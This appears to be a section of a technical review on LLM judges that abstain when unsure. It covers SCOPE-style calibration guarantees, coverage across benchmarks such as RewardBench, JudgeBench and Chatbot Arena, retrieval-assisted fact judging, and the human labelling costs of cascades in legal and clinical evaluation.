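Published comparisons change other things besides the promise. Badshah and colleagues compared SCOPE with Jung and colleagues' exact-bound procedure on MT-Bench at a 90% target. SCOPE covered 24.6% to 54.3% of pairs, depending on the judge, and the exact-bound procedure covered 17.1% to 22.6%. But they gave the exact-bound procedure a much coarser confidence score, which was the share of five simulated annotators who voted for the winning answer. That share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the threshold can only admit or exclude whole blocks of pairs. In the five-band example, a threshold that had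 to fall between bands would reduce coverage at a 90% target from 50% to 40%, even with no safety margin. Jung and colleagues' own score averages the annotators' probabilities and has no such steps. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap in coverage comes from the promise.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using factual questions. With an error limit of 15%, a rule close to SCOPE's accepted 46.2% of answers on a set of conversational questions and 58.7% on a set of medical ones. A rule with a high-probability guarantee accepted about 6 and 7 percentage points less, respectively. That rule used Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser than the exact binomial bound, so the exact bound would probably have reduced coverage less.

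Neither promise implies the other. Suppose a method has 8% disagreement on nine calibration sets in ten and 40% on the tenth, with equal coverage each time. It would keep the high-probability promise at a 90% agreement target, but its average disagreement would be above 11%. SCOPE is a reasonable choice for a team that recalibrates for every project and cares about its long-run average. A team that will calibrate once and train a model on the result gets little reassurance from an average over calibration sets it never drew.

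### A gap in the average promise

A judge that matches people 78% of the time at every level of confidence is a counterexample to SCOPE's theorem, which states that the average promise holds for any judge and any confidence score. At a 90% target, the user should accept nothing from this judge. But in about 8% of calibration sets (0.78^10), its ten most confident verdicts all match, which is enough for a threshold to qualify. Whenever SCOPE accepts anything from this judge, the expected disagreement is 22%, so the average over accepted verdicts is also 22%, above the 10% that the target allows.

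The proof wrongly treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items at the chosen threshold. The user chose that threshold because the calibration items did well there, and a new item had no part in the choice. This doesn't matter for some error measures, because they can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. SCOPE's balance can move either way, since a stricter threshold removes matches as well as disagreements. Lin and Dong make the same point about the loss behind their own rule, and they claim only that the error rate comes under control as the calibration set grows.

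Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives what can be promised for a nearly identical rule. The target holds up to a slack of

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the size of the whole calibration set, and K is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the confidence ranking when the user leaves out one item. Angelopoulos expects K to be small if confidence ranks the verdicts well, because one item then makes little difference. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* reaches a compatible result for a general class of rules. The 2026 paper finds that the excess shrinks as the calibration set grows, but that no proof can remove it without further assumptions.

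On the benchmarks above, the gap seems to matter little. At a 90% target, SCOPE's average disagreement on Chatbot Arena was 9.7% to 9.9% for all four judges. The gap could matter more at strict targets. Angelopoulos applies the slack directly to agreement among accepted verdicts, but his theorem limits an average over all items, so the slack has to be divided by coverage. If K averages 5 and the calibration set has 1,000 items, the slack at a 95% target is about 1 point at full coverage but about 18 points at the 5.2% coverage Qwen2.5-7B reached. These figures are a worst case, and the true excess may be far smaller, but the average guarantee is still weakest for a judge that accepts few verdicts.

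## How coverage varies with difficulty, domain and judge

At a 90% agreement target, the open model Qwen2.5-14B accepted 89% of its verdicts on one benchmark and 11% on another. Both tests used the same confidence score and acceptance rule, and only the items and their labels differed, so coverage on one kind of work is a poor guide to coverage on another.

### Three causes of low coverage

Sometimes the judge is simply wrong too often. Even if its confidence score ranks every match above every mismatch, coverage cannot exceed

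unfiltered agreement ÷ target agreement

A judge that matches the human label on 60% of items can cover at most 67% of them if the target is 90% agreement on the items it labels. At that target, the limit rises only if the judge matches the human label more often.

Sometimes the judge's confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct labels. A judge that matches the human label on 80% of items but is equally confident about all of them has zero coverage at a 90% target, even though it makes half as many mistakes as the judge with 67% coverage.

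Annotators may also disagree with each other. If one in five dissents on every pair, even a judge that always picks the majority's answer will agree with single labels only 80% of the time, so it can't meet a 90% target. In the data this looks the same as an uninformative confidence score, but a more informative score wouldn't help. Collecting several labels per item and comparing the judge with the majority label would help, because this judge always agrees with the majority.

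### SCOPE on five benchmarks

Badshah and colleagues ran SCOPE on three benchmarks with all their judges, and on two others with the smaller Qwen models. RewardBench contains pairs for testing reward models, which score outputs during training. PKU-SafeRLHF compares answers for safety. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The table gives coverage at a 90% target, with dashes for combinations they did not report.

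| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Skywork-Critic-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% | 99.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% | 39.5% |
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 13.9% | 20.0% | – | – | – |
| JudgeBench | 2.3% | 11.4% | – | – | – |

Each column uses the same judge and method throughout, and each row uses the same items. Few other comparisons in this literature keep either the judge and method or the items constant. For example, Jin and colleagues report 31% to 52% coverage for their Qwen cascade at an 85% target, but their judges, confidence score and guarantee all differ from SCOPE's. Even within a column, the labels come from different sources. Experts labelled MT-Bench, visitors to a website labelled Chatbot Arena, and JudgeBench's labels record which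 answer is correct.

The next table compares Qwen2.5-14B's coverage with the maximum that a perfect confidence score would allow. In this table, unfiltered agreement is based on the judge's verdicts averaged over both presentation orders.

| Benchmark | Unfiltered agreement | Ceiling on coverage | Actual coverage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.4% | 97% | 89.2% | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 88% | 46.6% | 0.74 |
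| MT-Bench | 76.6% | 85% | 50.4% | 0.78 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 68.2% | 76% | 20.0% | 0.69 |
| JudgeBench | 60.4% | 67% | 11.4% | 0.60 |

In every row, imperfect confidence scores reduce coverage more than the judge's errors do. On JudgeBench, the judge's errors would remove 33 points of coverage even with perfect confidence scores, and the weak confidence score removes another 56. On Chatbot Arena, the two losses are 12 and 41 points. Some of the 41-point loss may be due to human disagreement, because no confidence score can predict which of two closely matched answers a single annotator will prefer.

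The ranking also explains why the judge covers more of MT-Bench than of Chatbot Arena, although it agrees with people less often on MT-Bench. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen2.5-14B matches fewer labels than Qwen2.5-7B (68.2% against 70.6%) but covers more pairs (20.0% against 13.9%), because its confidence separates matches from mismatches better.

Badshah and colleagues suggest that coverage is higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than on JudgeBench because the contrast between a safe and a harmful answer is usually clearer. But both judges' coverage on PKU-SafeRLHF is less than 60% of their coverage on MT-Bench, so safety comparisons were far from easy for them. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage on JudgeBench also varied widely between splits. It averaged 2.3% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which suggests that the judge accepted little or nothing in many of them.

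### What a better judge changes

A larger model doesn't reliably cover more. Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the experts on MT-Bench more often than Qwen2.5-14B, yet the two have almost the same coverage. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B covers more than Llama-3.1-70B, a model twice its size. Training a model specifically to judge helps only on some items. Skywork-Critic covers nearly all of RewardBench, where its agreement is already 90.4% without abstention, but it covers less of Chatbot Arena than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

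A change that makes a judge more accurate can make its confidence score useless. Badshah and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for five sampled verdicts per MT-Bench pair and took the majority. Agreement with the human labels rose from 73.8% to 84.3%, but the size of the majority had an AUROC of 0.41, so larger majorities were slightly less likely to be right. At a 90% target, such a judge would have to abstain on nearly every pair. On RewardBench, the majority verdict of Qwen2.5-14B matched 90.9% of labels, which is above that target, so the judge could accept every item without using a confidence score.

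Current models have reached that position on some tests. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Miao and colleagues tested seventeen judges, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 Astra picked the correct answer 93.1% of the time without abstaining. It made 24 errors, few enough for the exact bound with δ = 0.1 to certify a 90% target at full coverage. GPT-4.1 scored 71.7% on the same pairs. Qwen2.5-14B's 11% coverage is therefore due at least as much to the judge being older and smaller as to the benchmark.

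The sample behind that 11% is doubtful. Badshah and colleagues say they drew 2,000 pairs from each dataset, but Li and colleagues used 350 pairs from one part of JudgeBench and 270 from the other. If the larger sample contains repeated pairs, some will be in both the calibration and the test half, and the results will look steadier than they are.

### When people disagree

The cascade that Jung and colleagues built tends to decline the pairs that people find hard. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the declined pairs, against 90.2% on the accepted ones. The researchers also checked two shortcuts the judges might have taken. The ratio of the two answers' lengths was nearly the same in both groups (0.242 and 0.245), and word overlap between the answers was only slightly higher on the declined pairs (0.623 against 0.592). Neither difference was statistically significant.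 This makes it less likely that the cascade abstains merely because two answers look alike, but the checks don't rule out other shortcuts, such as relying on the topic.

The cascade's abstentions only loosely track human disagreement. If every pair had exactly three annotators, those averages would mean that annotators were unanimous on about 71% of the pairs the cascade accepted and about 44% of those it declined and sent to people. A better judge or confidence score could then let the cascade accept the unanimous pairs it declined.

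A judge that always chose the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen annotator on 81.5% of the declined pairs, so no judge could reach 90% agreement with single labels on that group as a whole. The true limit is probably lower than 81.5%, because a panel of three always produces a majority of at least two thirds, even when people in general are evenly split.

A stronger judge model seems to help a great deal where an answer is right or wrong, but much less where the label is one visitor's preference. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was right on 88.9% of JudgeBench pairs, but in Xu and Sun's experiment it matched only 68% of Chatbot Arena votes. Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model, scored 58% on JudgeBench and 77% on Badshah and colleagues' sample of Chatbot Arena. The prompts and the Arena samples differ, so the exact gaps mean little.

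Some labels are wrong. HaluEval is a dataset for testing whether judges can spot made-up claims, and its question-answering part supplies evidence with each question. Li and colleagues had a team member, who saw neither the labels nor the verdicts, recheck the answers where either of two judges had disagreed with the label. Of 26 rechecked answers where both judges had disagreed with it, 24 had labels that the evidence didn't support. After correction, one judge's agreement on a sample of 240 answers rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, and GPT-6's rose from 86.7% to 98.3%. With a 90% target, both judges would have to abstain under the original labels but could judge every answer under the corrected ones. The recheck couldn't find wrong labels that both judges had matched, so the corrected figures are somewhat generous.

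Errors in the calibration labels reduce coverage more when the judge has a smaller margin above the target level of agreement. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the coverage of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 98% to 82% on RewardBench and from 51% to 23% on MT-Bench.

### Factual questions and web search

A judge that lacks a fact can look it up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah et al., August 2026) tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), PopQA (well-known and obscure entities), Natural Questions (real search queries) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one source). One model answered each question, and a judge decided whether the answer was true or false.

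When the judge's first verdict falls below its threshold, the system searches the web with the original question and gives the judge the top three results. The judge then gives a second verdict, which has its own threshold. The table shows coverage with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the smaller Qwen3-8B answering the questions.

| Question set | 95% target | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
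| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 64% | 86% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 56% | 81% | 99% |

Coverage drops much faster on PopQA than on HotpotQA between the 90% and 95% targets because Qwen3-14B, after a search, already judges about 88% of PopQA answers correctly. It can reach 90% by declining only a few answers, but reaching 95% requires much better ranking.

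Coverage also depends on the model being evaluated. When Llama-3.1-70B answered the questions instead, the same judge's coverage at a 90% target fell from 89% to 4% on PopQA and from 78% to 46% on TriviaQA. Badshah and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger model's answers being more varied and requiring more knowledge to check. A developer who calibrates on a weak model's answers should therefore expect lower coverage on a stronger model's.

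The next table shows what searching adds at an 80% target, with Qwen3-8B as both judge and answering model. The first two columns give the share of correct verdicts without abstention.

| Question set | Correct without search | Correct with search | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
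| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Searching mainly fixes the judge's errors. On PopQA, it doubled the share of correct verdicts and raised coverage from almost zero to 100%. It doesn't always help, because on 14% to 29% of questions the search results made the judge less certain.

On HotpotQA, about three quarters of the improvement came from rewording the prompt rather than from the evidence. As a control, Badshah and colleagues ran the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. Coverage at the 80% target was still 57%, compared with 5% for the first prompt alone and 74% with real results. Perhaps a judge shown no results leans towards calling an answer false, which is often correct when a weak model wrote it. Badshah and colleagues write that no control without evidence exceeded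 7% on HotpotQA, which contradicts their own table.

The search stage also handles more questions than it needs to. Qwen3-14B could cover 87% of TriviaQA at an 80% target without searching, but in the combined system it settles only 45% before it searches. The procedure picks the pair of thresholds with the highest total coverage, without considering how many searches they require.

Trying every pair of thresholds and keeping the best weakens the guarantee, and with 1,000 calibration items there can be a million pairs. The last column of the table shows the results after a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. With δ = 0.05, a million pairs and a 90% target, a pair with no errors then needs 160 accepted verdicts to pass, instead of 29. At the 80% target, coverage hardly changes on the two easier sets but falls from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. At a 90% target, coverage on PopQA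 also falls, from 87% to zero.

Badshah and colleagues treat the uncorrected figures as their main results because average error stayed within the limit in all their tests. They argue plausibly that the correction is far too strict, since neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same items. A user who wants a valid guarantee could choose one pair of thresholds using half of the labelled items and test only that pair on the other half, which would need no correction.

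A better confidence score can raise coverage without changing the verdicts. Training a small add-on to predict whether the judge's verdicts were correct raised coverage of HotpotQA from 4% to 44% at a 90% target. Training used the same calibration items, so it needed no extra labels. But the add-on lowered coverage of TriviaQA from 12% to zero at a 95% target.

These figures measure agreement with labels that a second language model created from an answer key, not agreement with people. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, coverage of Natural Questions at an 85% target was 56% under those labels, but zero when an answer counted as correct only if its wording matched the reference exactly. Under that rule, a judge that accepts a correct paraphrase is marked wrong. Badshah and colleagues left out the items the judge declined instead of having people review them, so their coverage figures show how many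 items people would still have to label, but not how long that would take.

### Judging an answer without a reference

Li and colleagues asked three judges, without a reference or search results, whether each of 200 general chatbot responses contained made-up claims. Human annotators had found such claims in half of the responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement, no evidence | Average confidence | Agreement, summaries with the source text |
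|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 0.91 | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 | 69.3% |

All three were close to guessing and highly confident. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so its most confident verdicts were no more accurate than its least confident ones. A user who accepted every verdict with confidence above 0.9 would keep many labels that were little better than chance. Calibration labels would reveal the problem, because about 46 of 100 accepted verdicts would disagree with the human label, and a 90% target allows five. Coverage would be zero at any useful target.

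The judges did better on 400 summaries, where they could see the document. The texts and the origin of the labels also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the document. Judges can still do well without a reference on other tasks. In Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, they pick the better of two answers far more often than chance, whereas the task they failed requires knowing a fact to tell whether an answer invented it.

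JEV is a commercial service from TypeSafe AI that returns a verdict and a probability for each option, without an explanation. The September 2026 study lists all four researchers as affiliated with Carnegie Mellon University. Its main subject is a cascade in which JEV passes uncertain items to GPT-6 Astra instead of a person, with a threshold meant to keep accuracy within two points of GPT-6's. The share of items JEV accepts is therefore not coverage at a target level of human agreement.

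The results can still be read as points on a risk-coverage curve. With a threshold of 0.9, JEV accepted 75% of the RewardBench pairs and matched the label on 98.2% of those. On JudgeBench it accepted 35% and matched the label on 94.3% of those. In a live test on two further sets of hard questions, with a separate threshold for each, the cascade escalated 74% of pairs to GPT-6. If people had taken GPT-6's place, they would have had to label all of those pairs.

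### Domains and thresholds

Broad labels such as "code" or "safety" predict coverage poorly. Li and colleagues compared JEV with GPT-6 by skill and found that they scored within about two points of each other wherever a judge could find the verdict directly in the text, as with refusals of harmful requests or claims to check against supplied evidence. JEV trailed by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer. Code tasks include both kinds. Both judges were right on at least 99% of pairs where the bug was visible in the program, but JEV trailed by 21 points on programming problems where it had to trace what the code would do.

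Writing style can mislead a confident judge in any domain. RM-Bench, another benchmark, presents the same correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. Among JEV's verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more, 1.5% were wrong when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 7.9% when the incorrect answer was. A threshold calibrated on a set with few elaborate incorrect answers would therefore be too low for a pool that contains many.

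Badshah and colleagues tested how well a threshold set on one benchmark works on another. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, a threshold set on RewardBench for 90% agreement gave 98% coverage on Chatbot Arena, but the judge disagreed with people on 20% of the accepted verdicts, twice the limit. In the other direction, disagreement was 4%, well within the limit, but the judge covered only 71% of RewardBench when it could have covered 98%. Moving thresholds between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which both consist of chatbot answers, did much less harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, disagreement stayed between 9% and 11% in both directions.

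Badshah and colleagues' two papers don't report coverage for clinical notes, legal documents, long transcripts of AI agents, or any specific language other than English. JudgeBench includes coding questions, but Badshah and colleagues report only one figure for the whole benchmark. Lin and Dong's rule accepted 59% of answers to medical questions at an 85% target, but the model in that experiment was answering the questions, not judging answers. Anyone using a judge in these areas has to measure coverage on their own items.

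Having three people label each of 200 such items would show which cause is responsible. If the three often disagree, a stronger judge won't do much to raise coverage against single labels, and the user needs majority labels or a lower target. If they mostly agree but the judge often differs from them, the judge needs more knowledge, through a stronger model or a search tool. If the judge is usually right but its errors are spread across all levels of confidence, the user needs a different confidence score. This test takes 600 labels instead of 200, a noticeable increase for a project of a few thousand items but negligible for one of a million.

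## Human cost against full human evaluation and unfiltered judging

With an 85% agreement target on Chatbot Arena, Jung and colleagues' cascade covered 63.2% of pairs after calibration on 500 human-labelled pairs. Counting those 500 labels, this coverage saves 32% of the human labels in a project of 1,000 pairs and 60% in a project of 10,000. The share of working hours saved can differ, because people may need longer to label the pairs that the judge declines.

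### The cost formula

Suppose people label n items from a pool of N to calibrate a judge, which then covers a share c of the rest. They also check a of its accepted verdicts as an audit. If r people label each item, the work takes

human minutes = r × [n × t + (1 − c)(N − n) × t_esc + a × t_acc]

Here t_acc is the time one person needs to label an item the judge would accept, and t_esc is the time for one it would escalate. The time for a random item, t, is the average of the two, weighted by coverage. If the project recalibrates, n includes the labels from every round. The formula leaves out writing guidelines and training annotators, which a project without a judge also has to do.

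Full human evaluation takes r × N × t minutes. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives

minutes saved = r × t_acc × [c(N − n) − a]

The saving is the time people would have spent on the accepted verdicts that nobody checks.

### Calibration labels and break-even size

Without audits, the saving in labels rather than minutes is c(N − n) if the calibration items come from the pool of N items, since people would have had to label those items anyway. If people label items from outside the pool for calibration, the saving is cN − n. The table uses 63.2% coverage (c) and 500 calibration labels (n).

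| Items in the pool | Labels saved, calibration items from the pool | Labels saved, calibration items from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 11% | −20% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 13% |
| 2,400 | 50% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 63% |

Calibrating on outside items breaks even at n ÷ c (calibration labels divided by coverage), or about 791 items. The break-even point rises quickly as coverage falls. In Badshah and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-14B covered 11.4% of pairs after calibration on 1,000, so a project that collected those 1,000 labels separately would need about 8,800 pairs to break even.

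If a developer already has suitable labels from earlier work, calibration needs no extra labelling. The risk is that the new items differ from the old ones.

A developer can run an unfiltered judge without any human labels, but then doesn't know how often it agrees with people. Labelling 500 random items would estimate an agreement rate of 78.5% to within about 3.6 percentage points. A careful developer might therefore collect as many labels for an unfiltered judge as an abstaining judge needs for calibration. In that case, abstention adds only the human work of labelling the escalated items.

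### Four ways to label 1,000 pairs

With five simulated annotators, GPT-4 matched the human label on 78.5% of Chatbot Arena pairs when it judged every pair. The cascade matched the human label on 85.8% of accepted verdicts. The next table uses these two rates to calculate results for 1,000 pairs. The calculation treats every human label as correct and leaves out calibration.

| Policy | Human labels | Disagreements left | Labels per disagreement removed |
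|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered GPT-4 | 0 | 215 | – |
| GPT-4, with people reviewing a random 368 pairs | 368 | 136 | 4.7 |
| Cascade, with people labelling the 368 escalated pairs | 368 | 90 | 2.9 |
| Full human labelling | 1,000 | 0 | 4.7 |

Having people label the 368 escalated pairs removes 125 disagreements, compared with 79 for the same number of random pairs. Escalation removes more because the judge is more often wrong on the pairs where it abstains. Removing the last 90 disagreements would take another 632 labels, or about seven per disagreement.

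Raising the agreement target from 80% to 90% barely changes the number of human labels needed to remove each disagreement. At the 80% target, Jung and colleagues' cascade covered 79.1% of pairs with 81.7% agreement, so out of every 1,000 pairs, people would label 209 and about 145 disagreements would remain. At the 90% target, it covered 48.1% with 90.8% agreement, so people would label 519 and about 44 disagreements would remain. Compared with unfiltered judging, both targets require about three labels for each disagreement removed. A developer willing to pay for three labels to remove one disagreement therefore has little reason to stop at 80%. Going from the 90% target to full human labelling takes about 11 labels per disagreement removed.

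Calibration narrows the gap in a pool this small. If people label 500 of the 1,000 pairs for calibration, the cascade sends 184 of the other 500 to people, which brings the total to 684 human labels and leaves about 45 disagreements. Reviewing 684 random pairs and keeping GPT-4's verdict on the rest would leave about 68 disagreements.

### If escalated pairs take longer

Jung and colleagues recruited 21 annotators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to study which pairs the cascade abstains on. They required a bachelor's degree and a score above 80% on ten test examples, and paid $15 an hour. In the guidelines, they warned annotators that checking claims in the answers would often require outside sources.

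The paper doesn't report labelling time per pair, so suppose a person needs three minutes for a pair the cascade would accept and six for one it would escalate. Labelling all 1,000 pairs then takes 68 hours and costs $1,026 at that wage. Labelling only the 368 escalated pairs takes 37 hours and costs $552. The cascade removes 63% of the labels but only 46% of the hours.

The cascade's advantage over random review also shrinks when escalated pairs are slow to review. Random pairs include both quick and slow ones, so people could review about 538 of them in the same 37 hours. That would leave 99 disagreements, compared with 90 for the cascade. If escalated pairs took more than about 2.4 times as long as accepted ones, random review would remove more disagreements per hour.

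That limit follows from how often a human label changes the result. Labelling an escalated pair removes a disagreement about 34% of the time (125 out of 368), and labelling an accepted one does so about 14% of the time. The first is worth 2.4 times as much as the second, so it can take up to 2.4 times as long. (The 34% is approximate, because it combines GPT-4's unfiltered results with those of a cascade that includes weaker judges.)

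A developer can find the ratio without extra labels by recording how long each calibration label takes. Once the threshold is set, the developer can calculate the average time for items above it and for items below it.

### If each pair needs three annotators

If the developer would otherwise have had three people label every pair, the cascade still saves 63% of the labels, because it needs 1,104 instead of 3,000. But many projects use one label per pair. If such a project sends each escalated pair to three people because those pairs are contentious, it needs 1,104 labels, more than the 1,000 needed for full human evaluation. In that case, the cascade saves labels only if the judge covers more than two thirds of the pool.

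Asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree reduces the number of labels needed. On the pairs the cascade escalated, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority. If each pair had exactly three annotators, the first two would disagree on about 37% of these pairs. The 368 escalated pairs would then need about 872 labels, 13% fewer than labelling every pair once, including those the cascade judged.

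Collecting only one label per escalated pair is cheaper, but it leaves more minority opinions in the finished set. A single annotator who agrees with the majority 81.5% of the time would give the minority's answer on about 68 of the 368 pairs. Full human labelling with one person per pair has the same weakness, so the zero in the last row of the table above is correct only if one person's choice counts as the right answer.

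### Audits and recalibration

Coverage doesn't show whether agreement has fallen, so a long project has to keep collecting some human labels. People need to check about 180 accepted verdicts for an audit to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in disagreement from 13% to 20%, with a 10% chance of a false alarm. That number doesn't depend on batch size, so people have to check a larger share of the verdicts in a small batch.

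The table shows the effect on a project that evaluates 2,000 pairs a month for a year, assuming coverage stays at 63.2% and each calibration uses 500 pairs from the current batch.

| Schedule | Human labels saved, out of 24,000 | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once, no audits | 14,852 | 62% |
| Calibrate every quarter | 13,904 | 58% |
| Calibrate once, audit 180 accepted verdicts in each later month | 12,872 | 54% |
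| Calibrate every month | 11,376 | 47% |

Labelling a calibration item adds less work than labelling an audit item. Audits check verdicts the judge had already settled, so every audit label is extra work. But people would have had to label 37% of the calibration items anyway, because the judge would have escalated them. Quarterly calibration therefore takes less extra labelling than monthly audits, and it also gives the developer a new threshold. But a drop in agreement can go unnoticed for up to three months.

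Recalibration can also reduce total labelling by raising coverage. When Jung and colleagues used different chatbots in the calibration and test items, coverage was 55.4% instead of 63.2%. If recalibrating with 500 new labels restored the higher figure, it would save more labels than it used in any batch of more than about 4,050 pairs. For smaller batches, the only reason to recalibrate is to keep agreement at the target.

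### Lawyers checking contract answers

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tested a judge on answers to questions about contracts, where human review is expensive because it takes lawyers' time. Several of them work at Robin AI, a legal AI company, and the paper presents the result as a commercial use of the judge.

The judge splits each answer into separate statements and tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also lists important points that the answer omits. The tags give two scores between 0 and 1:

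correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

relevance = 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant) and R = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

An answer skips human review if it scores 1 for correctness and at least 0.80 for relevance. Lawyers review all other answers. The relevance threshold is 0.85 for a subset of LegalBench, a public benchmark of legal reasoning.

These scores measure the quality of an answer, not the judge's confidence. An answer that the judge marks wrong with high confidence still goes to a lawyer, who may add nothing to the verdict. If the judge finds no fault, the answer goes through even when confidence is low. Enguehard and colleagues also set no target level of agreement, so the share of cleared answers isn't coverage at a fixed level.

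| Contracts | Answers | Cleared without review | Review hours before | Estimated hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreements | 100 | 46% | 10 | 5 |
| Side letters | 90 | 40% | 15 | 9 |
| Limited partnership agreements | 120 | 13% | 15 | 13 |
| All nine types | 870 | 31% | 107 | 74 |
| LegalBench subset, one reviewer | 150 | 34% | 8.25 | 5.45 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 50% time savings is for non-disclosure agreements, the best of the nine types. It is rounded up from 46%, the share of answers the judge cleared. The estimated saving across all nine types is about 31%. For LegalBench, the paper reports 30%, slightly less than the 34% calculated from its own numbers.

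The hours before triage were timed, but the hours after it were only estimated. On LegalBench the estimate is the original time multiplied by 99/150, the share of answers left to review. This assumes that an escalated answer takes as long to review as a cleared one, which seems unlikely. In escalated answers, the judge found errors, omissions or irrelevant material, and a lawyer has to look into each of these. If escalated answers took twice as long as cleared ones, the saving would fall from 34% to 20% on LegalBench, and from 31% to 18% on the company's own contracts.

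Lawyers may also spend much of their review time reading the contract itself. They told the researchers that they search it for anything the answer has missed, and one finishes by scrolling through the whole document. The company's dataset has about 20 questions per contract. If reading the contract took half of the review time and the judge cleared 31% of the questions, the lawyer would save only about 15% of the time, because the remaining questions would still require reading the contract. The same problem arises when several items share one long document, such as a patient's record or the transcript of an AI agent's work. Escalating whole documents instead of single questions would avoid this, but the judge would then have to clear every question about a document to save any reading time.

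On the company's contracts, lawyers gave the cleared answers an average correctness between 0.97 and 1 for every contract type. But Enguehard and colleagues note that typically more than 90% of answers were fully correct to begin with. On LegalBench, the lawyers' average for the 51 cleared answers was 0.96, which could mean eight answers with small errors or two that were completely wrong. An agreement target would distinguish these cases, because it depends on how many cleared answers a lawyer would have rejected.

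There is better evidence that the triage picks out the answers that need review. On LegalBench, the judge's tags matched the lawyers' tags 72% to 78% of the time on answers the triage cleared, but only about half the time on those it sent for review.

An agreement target for relevance would be hard to meet with a single lawyer's label per answer. Two lawyers who scored the same LegalBench answers on a five-point scale gave identical relevance scores only 53% of the time, and the tool's breakdown of answers into statements raised this only to 54%. For correctness, the breakdown raised the rate of identical scores from 77% to 88%. The breakdown could therefore help an abstaining judge by making human labels more consistent, even if it saved no labelling time.

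Neither Jung and colleagues nor Badshah and colleagues timed people on the items their judges declined. Enguehard and colleagues timed people but did not set a target level of agreement, so none of the three studies shows how many hours an abstaining judge saves at a given level of agreement.

### Clinicians in Rwanda

Savings are much larger when the judge never abstains. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and AI judges rate about 3,000 responses to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The responses came from five language models and from local clinicians. The raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and understanding of the local context.

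The clinicians earned about $9.17 per response evaluated. The most expensive judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, cost about $0.12 per response, which is 75 times less. The $9.17 figure may be too low, because two clinicians rated each response and a third led a discussion whenever their scores differed by more than a point. If each of the two raters received $9.17, human evaluation cost more than $18 per response.

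Claude 4.1 Opus was also the best of the five judges, but it matched the clinicians on only four of the eleven criteria. A match meant that its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. A weighted combination of judges matched the clinicians on five. Every judge failed on potential for demographic bias. The judges gave nearly all responses a perfect score, while the clinicians saw bias in some of them.

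A judge can match clinicians' average score without agreeing with them about individual responses. For example, a judge that gave every response a 3 would match a human average of 3. The study therefore also compared scores response by response, using weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of judges agreed most, averaging 0.53, followed by pairs of clinicians at 0.32 and pairs of one judge and one clinician at 0.22.

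The 75-fold saving would be much smaller if the judge abstained on some responses and clinicians rated those at $9.17 each. If the judge covered 63.2% of responses, as on Chatbot Arena, the average cost would be $0.12 + 0.368 × $9.17, or about $3.50 per response, which is 2.6 times less than full human evaluation. With 90% coverage, the cost would be about $1.04, nearly nine times less. When people review even a tenth of the responses, their pay makes up most of the cost, so using a cheaper judge would save little.

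High coverage is also harder to reach when each item has many scores. If a judge were confident enough on each of eleven criteria 90% of the time, and the criteria were independent, it would be confident enough on all eleven for only 31% of responses. Confidence is probably correlated across criteria, so the real figure would be higher. Clinicians could instead score only the criteria on which the judge abstained, but they would still have to read the question and the response.

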